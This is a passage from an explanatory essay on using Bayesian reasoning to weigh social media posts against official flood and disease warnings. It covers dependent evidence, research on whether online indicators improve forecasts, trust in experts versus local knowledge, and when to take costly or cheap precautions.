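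If officials would give an all-clear whether or not there was danger, for instance because they conceal bad news, its ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 67 percent. The announcement then isn't evidence either way. A denial is evidence of danger only if officials issue denials more often when there is danger than when there isn't, which can happen if they comment only when something has gone wrong.

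If every town gets either a warning or an all-clear, the 1,000 towns on the stormy night divide as follows.

| Posts and official statement | Endangered towns | Safe towns | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge, warning | 112 | 4 | 97% |
| No surge, warning | 28 | 36 | 44% |
| Surge, all-clear | 48 | 76 | 39% |
| No surge, all-clear | 12 | 684 | 2% |

These rates are invented. Real ones have to come from past events, and they change. If national news makes posts surge in 40 percent of safe towns instead of 10, the likelihood ratio of a surge falls from 8 to 2, and a surge raises a 20 percent chance of danger only to 33 percent. *Social Media as a Tool for Public Health*, a review of disease surveillance, reports that indicators based on social media worked well for some diseases and periods but poorly for others. A ratio estimated from one winter's flu is therefore unreliable for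 the next epidemic and can't be used for a flood.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the posts and the announcement are independent given whether a town is in danger. This means that among endangered towns, officials are just as likely to give an all-clear where posts surge as where they don't, and that the same is true among safe towns.

The assumption fails if people post because of the official statement. Suppose residents share every warning so widely that posts surge wherever officials issue one. A warning has a ratio of 70 ÷ 5 = 14, which raises a 20 percent chance of danger to 78 percent. Multiplying by another 8 for the surge gives 97 percent, even though the posts added no information.

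If an emergency manager issues a warning because of a surge in posts, residents may mistake the warning for independent confirmation of what they posted. But an all-clear deserves more weight if the manager read the posts and sent someone to the streets they named than if it was based on a distant gauge.

The same problem arises among the posts themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how much a second person's agreement should add once someone has heard the first. The answer is another likelihood ratio:

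chance of agreeing if the claim is true ÷ chance of agreeing if it is false,

where both chances assume that the first person has already made the claim. A guru's blind followers agree either way, so the ratio is 1 and their number is irrelevant. Less devoted followers can be just as uninformative. If a woman shares 40 percent of her friend's flood posts whether or not they are true, her sharing one adds nothing. If she looks out of the window first, and so shares 40 percent of the true ones but 10 percent of the false ones, the ratio is 4.

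In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady argues that dependent opinions can add something, and that Goldman's formal argument to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption. His *Rumour Has It* (2006) defends rumours as an important and irreplaceable source of knowledge.

There is a good case for giving some copies a little weight. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes Jennifer Lackey's argument that someone who copies an answer after checking that its source is reliable provides some evidence about the source. A careful local journalist who reposts a flood report may therefore add some evidence without having seen the flood. This fits Goldman's ratio, since a careful journalist would repost fewer false reports than true ones. The argument doesn't help much with a rumour that most people pass on unchecked.

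Barnett's test is whether anyone could have predicted the agreement. If one person judges a chicken's sex by its head movements and millions judge it by its strut, and both methods are equally reliable, the millions count for no more than the one, because they will all be right or wrong together. Likewise, 10,000 residents who check the same app and post that the river is normal count for no more than one.

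*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) discusses how combining people's probabilities also depends on whether they have the same information. Suppose two neighbours each start with a 20 percent chance of danger and arrive at 67 percent. If they have read the same posts, their combined estimate should still be 67 percent. If each has independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, the combined odds are 0.25 × 8 × 8 = 16, which is a probability of about 94 percent.

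A reader can't calculate these ratios while scrolling, but can look for signs that posts have separate origins. Someone who had seen only a national headline would struggle to write that the water has reached the second step of the library, though anyone can invent a convincing detail. Photographs taken from several different windows are better evidence than one photograph posted several times. A post written before the first warning can't be repeating it. Accounts with no connection to one another are less likely to share a source, though two strangers may have watched the same broadcast.

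Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Influenza Surveillance Using DeepSeek-Augmented BERT Classification on Chinese Social Media*, tried to separate personal reports from repeated news. They collected 389,959 Weibo posts from Guangdong in 2025 and removed duplicates, advertisements, news and institutional posts, which left 99,158. They then had a language model label a sample of these to train a smaller program. They told the language model to reject posts about past illness, posts about people outside the author's immediate family, and posts that only expressed worry or discussed the news. The smaller program accepted 30 percent of the remaining posts.

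Weekly changes in the resulting index correlated at 0.52 with changes in official flu figures, against 0.48 for a simple keyword method. With only 44 weeks of data, chance could easily explain that difference. The index rose and peaked about a week before the official figures, but only in a single winter wave, and the weekly changes matched best with no time shift. Chen and colleagues did not test whether adding the index to official data would have improved a forecast.

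### How much do online signals add to official data?

A signal can match official figures closely and still be useless to someone who already has them. McDonald, Bien and colleagues therefore began with a model that predicted COVID-19 cases from earlier cases alone, then added one indicator at a time and measured how much the forecasts improved (*Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, 2021).

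The forecasts predicted cases 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 US hospital regions between June and December 2020. Three of the five indicators came from medical insurance claims. The other two were the volume of Google searches about losing taste or smell and a survey that asked Facebook users whether they knew anyone ill in their community. The searches and the survey drew on what ordinary people had noticed, as social media posts do, though none of the indicators counted posts.

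All five indicators improved the forecasts overall, though one of the three based on claims barely did. McDonald and colleagues call the gains "clear but modest." The best models, which used past cases as well as an indicator, were only about 20 percent more accurate than assuming that cases would stay level, and about 10 percent at the longest range. The gains disappeared when the researchers replaced the indicators with random noise, so the indicators contained information that past cases lacked. Even the Facebook survey, which later badly overstated vaccination, helped. The model learned how the answers moved with cases, so their level didn't have to be right.

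The indicators helped most when cases were flat or falling, which is when a warning matters least. When cases were rising, only the Google searches improved the forecasts on average. The gains also shrank for forecasts further ahead and were less clear for whole states. McDonald and colleagues suggest that state case counts are less noisy, which leaves less for another source to correct. If so, posts should help most in small places, though these also have the fewest posts.

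For most indicators, the researchers used only the figures available on the day of each forecast, because using later, corrected figures made the forecasts look up to 10 percent more accurate. For Google searches, however, they used the final values with no delay, although Google was publishing them at least a week late in 2020. This gave Google searches, the only indicator that helped during upswings, an advantage over the others in the test.

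Earlier work on flu found a larger gain. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) cites a 2014 study by Paul and colleagues in which tweets reduced the error of one-week-ahead flu forecasts by roughly 30 percent. Official flu figures were one to two weeks old when they appeared, whereas US COVID-19 case counts were about a day old, so tweets could add more to the flu forecasts.

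In a newer test that used posts directly, *A deep learning approach for enhancing pandemic prediction*, Wu, Tanim and colleagues (2025) forecast COVID-19 in South Carolina's 46 counties with and without data on the tone of Twitter posts. They scored each forecast by dividing the smaller of the predicted and actual numbers by the larger, so predicting 100 cases when there were 80 scores 80 percent. The table shows how much adding the posts changed the typical score for cases.

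| Period | 1–7 days ahead | 1–5 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021–March 2022 | +4.9% to +10.5% | +9.0% to +14.8% |
| May–October 2022 | −4.2% to +4.1% | −2.7% to +10.1% |
| December 2022–February 2023 | −3.6% to +3.5% | −0.5% to +7.5% |

The posts consistently improved forecasts in the first Omicron wave but made some worse after that. In the second period, even the full model's daily forecasts were at most 2.3 percent better than repeating the latest case figure.

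Wu and colleagues suggest that posts are most valuable when an epidemic is changing quickly and people are talking about it. This seems to conflict with the finding that most indicators helped least during upswings. But the first Omicron period included both a steep rise and a steep fall, so an average over it can't show which forecasts improved. The study was also retrospective, so the gain in live use could be smaller.

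How much an online signal adds depends on which other sources are already in use. When Xiao and colleagues left out tweets, their estimates of how much of each Houston ZIP code had flooded became clearly worse, but the error in their damage estimates rose by only 1.3 percentage points at most. Tweets added little to the damage estimates because calls to the city's 311 line already reported flooding at particular properties, and FEMA's records showed past patterns of damage.

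Sometimes a third source is more useful than either posts or official cases. *Comparative Performance of Wastewater, Clinical, and Digital Surveillance Indicators for COVID-19 Monitoring* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared several signals with reported cases in a southern Chinese city. Reported cases had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the share of hospital tests that were positive and 0.78 with the share of wastewater samples containing the virus.

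The tests did slightly better, but like the case count, they miss people who never go to a doctor. Wastewater includes those people, so if posts and case counts disagreed, a wastewater reading would be better independent evidence than another figure from the same hospitals.

### Trusting experts and trusting people on the spot

Most people can't check a hydrologist's model, so they have to decide whether to trust the hydrologist. Goldman argues that this trust need not be blind, because a layperson can look at an expert's credentials, interests and track record, how well the expert answers critics, and what other experts think.

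Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the prediction was right. A flood forecast is even easier to check, because residents only have to wait until the next morning. After a few years, they may have good reason to trust the forecaster without learning any hydrology.

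An official's interests can be a reason to trust their figures less. Goldman cites a comparison of cancer drug studies in which 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies did. A mayor who depends on tourism may be slow to close a beach. Online accounts can also be biased, for example if they earn money from alarming posts.

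Applying these tests can take some expertise. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of flooding hasn't failed if the river floods, and someone who doesn't understand this will misjudge the forecaster's record. Goldman claims only that laypeople can sometimes identify the better expert.

The best-known case for local knowledge is economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which is about who should plan an economy, not who should issue flood warnings. Hayek accepts that a well-chosen group of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but he argues that nearly everyone knows something useful about "the particular circumstances of time and place," such as which machine is standing idle or whose skills are going to waste.

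Knowledge of local conditions is hard to send to a central office. To compile statistics, officials have to treat things as alike even when they differ in location, quality and other details that may matter for a decision. A flood map may put two houses in the same risk band even though one has a blocked drain outside. Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" should make decisions that depend on such details.

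This argument supports reading posts more than counting them. A count of posts is also a statistic, and like the flood map, it leaves out the blocked drain. A count also works differently from the market prices that Hayek admired for combining scattered knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know why. Buyers have to pay for the tin they say they need, but people can exaggerate a flood online without paying anything.

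Hayek also recognises that people on the spot can't decide from local knowledge alone. A resident can see that the street is dry at six o'clock but not that a reservoir upstream is about to overflow. Someone can therefore reasonably believe a neighbour about the water in her kitchen and a hydrologist about how high the river will be at midnight, even if the two seem to disagree about whether the town is safe.

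### Cheap and costly precautions

People don't always have to settle who is right before acting. If a precaution would prevent the whole loss, it is worth taking when

chance of danger > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent.

Moving a $10,000 car uphill might cost $20 in time and trouble, so it is worth doing if the chance of a flood is above 0.2 percent. On the stormy night, given an official all-clear, the chance is 39 percent with a surge of posts and about 2 percent without one. Both are above 0.2 percent, so the owner should move the car without checking the posts or the official source.

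Hayek's argument is strongest for precautions like this, because the owner knows where the car is and which end of the street floods first, and a mistake does very little harm. But a precaution that carries little risk for one person can be harmful when thousands take it at once, as when parents in Veracruz raced across the city to collect their children from schools that nobody had attacked.

Evacuating even one nursing home is dangerous, because the move could injure or kill frail residents. Suppose the expected harm from moving them is half the harm that moving them would prevent in a flood. The manager should then evacuate only if the chance of a flood is above 50 percent. Based on the surge alone, the chance is 67 percent, but the all-clear lowers it to 39 percent, so the decision depends on whether the all-clear is trustworthy. Goldman's questions about officials' record and interests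 are therefore worth the manager's time, though not the car owner's.

Another check may help more than a long argument about whom to trust. Suppose a river gauge near the home would read high in 90 percent of endangered towns and 5 percent of safe ones, and that its errors are independent of the other evidence. A high reading would raise the chance of a flood from 39 to 92 percent, and a normal one would lower it to 6 percent. While someone goes to read the gauge, the manager can call the drivers and move the residents' medicines upstairs, which does little harm if the river doesn't flood.
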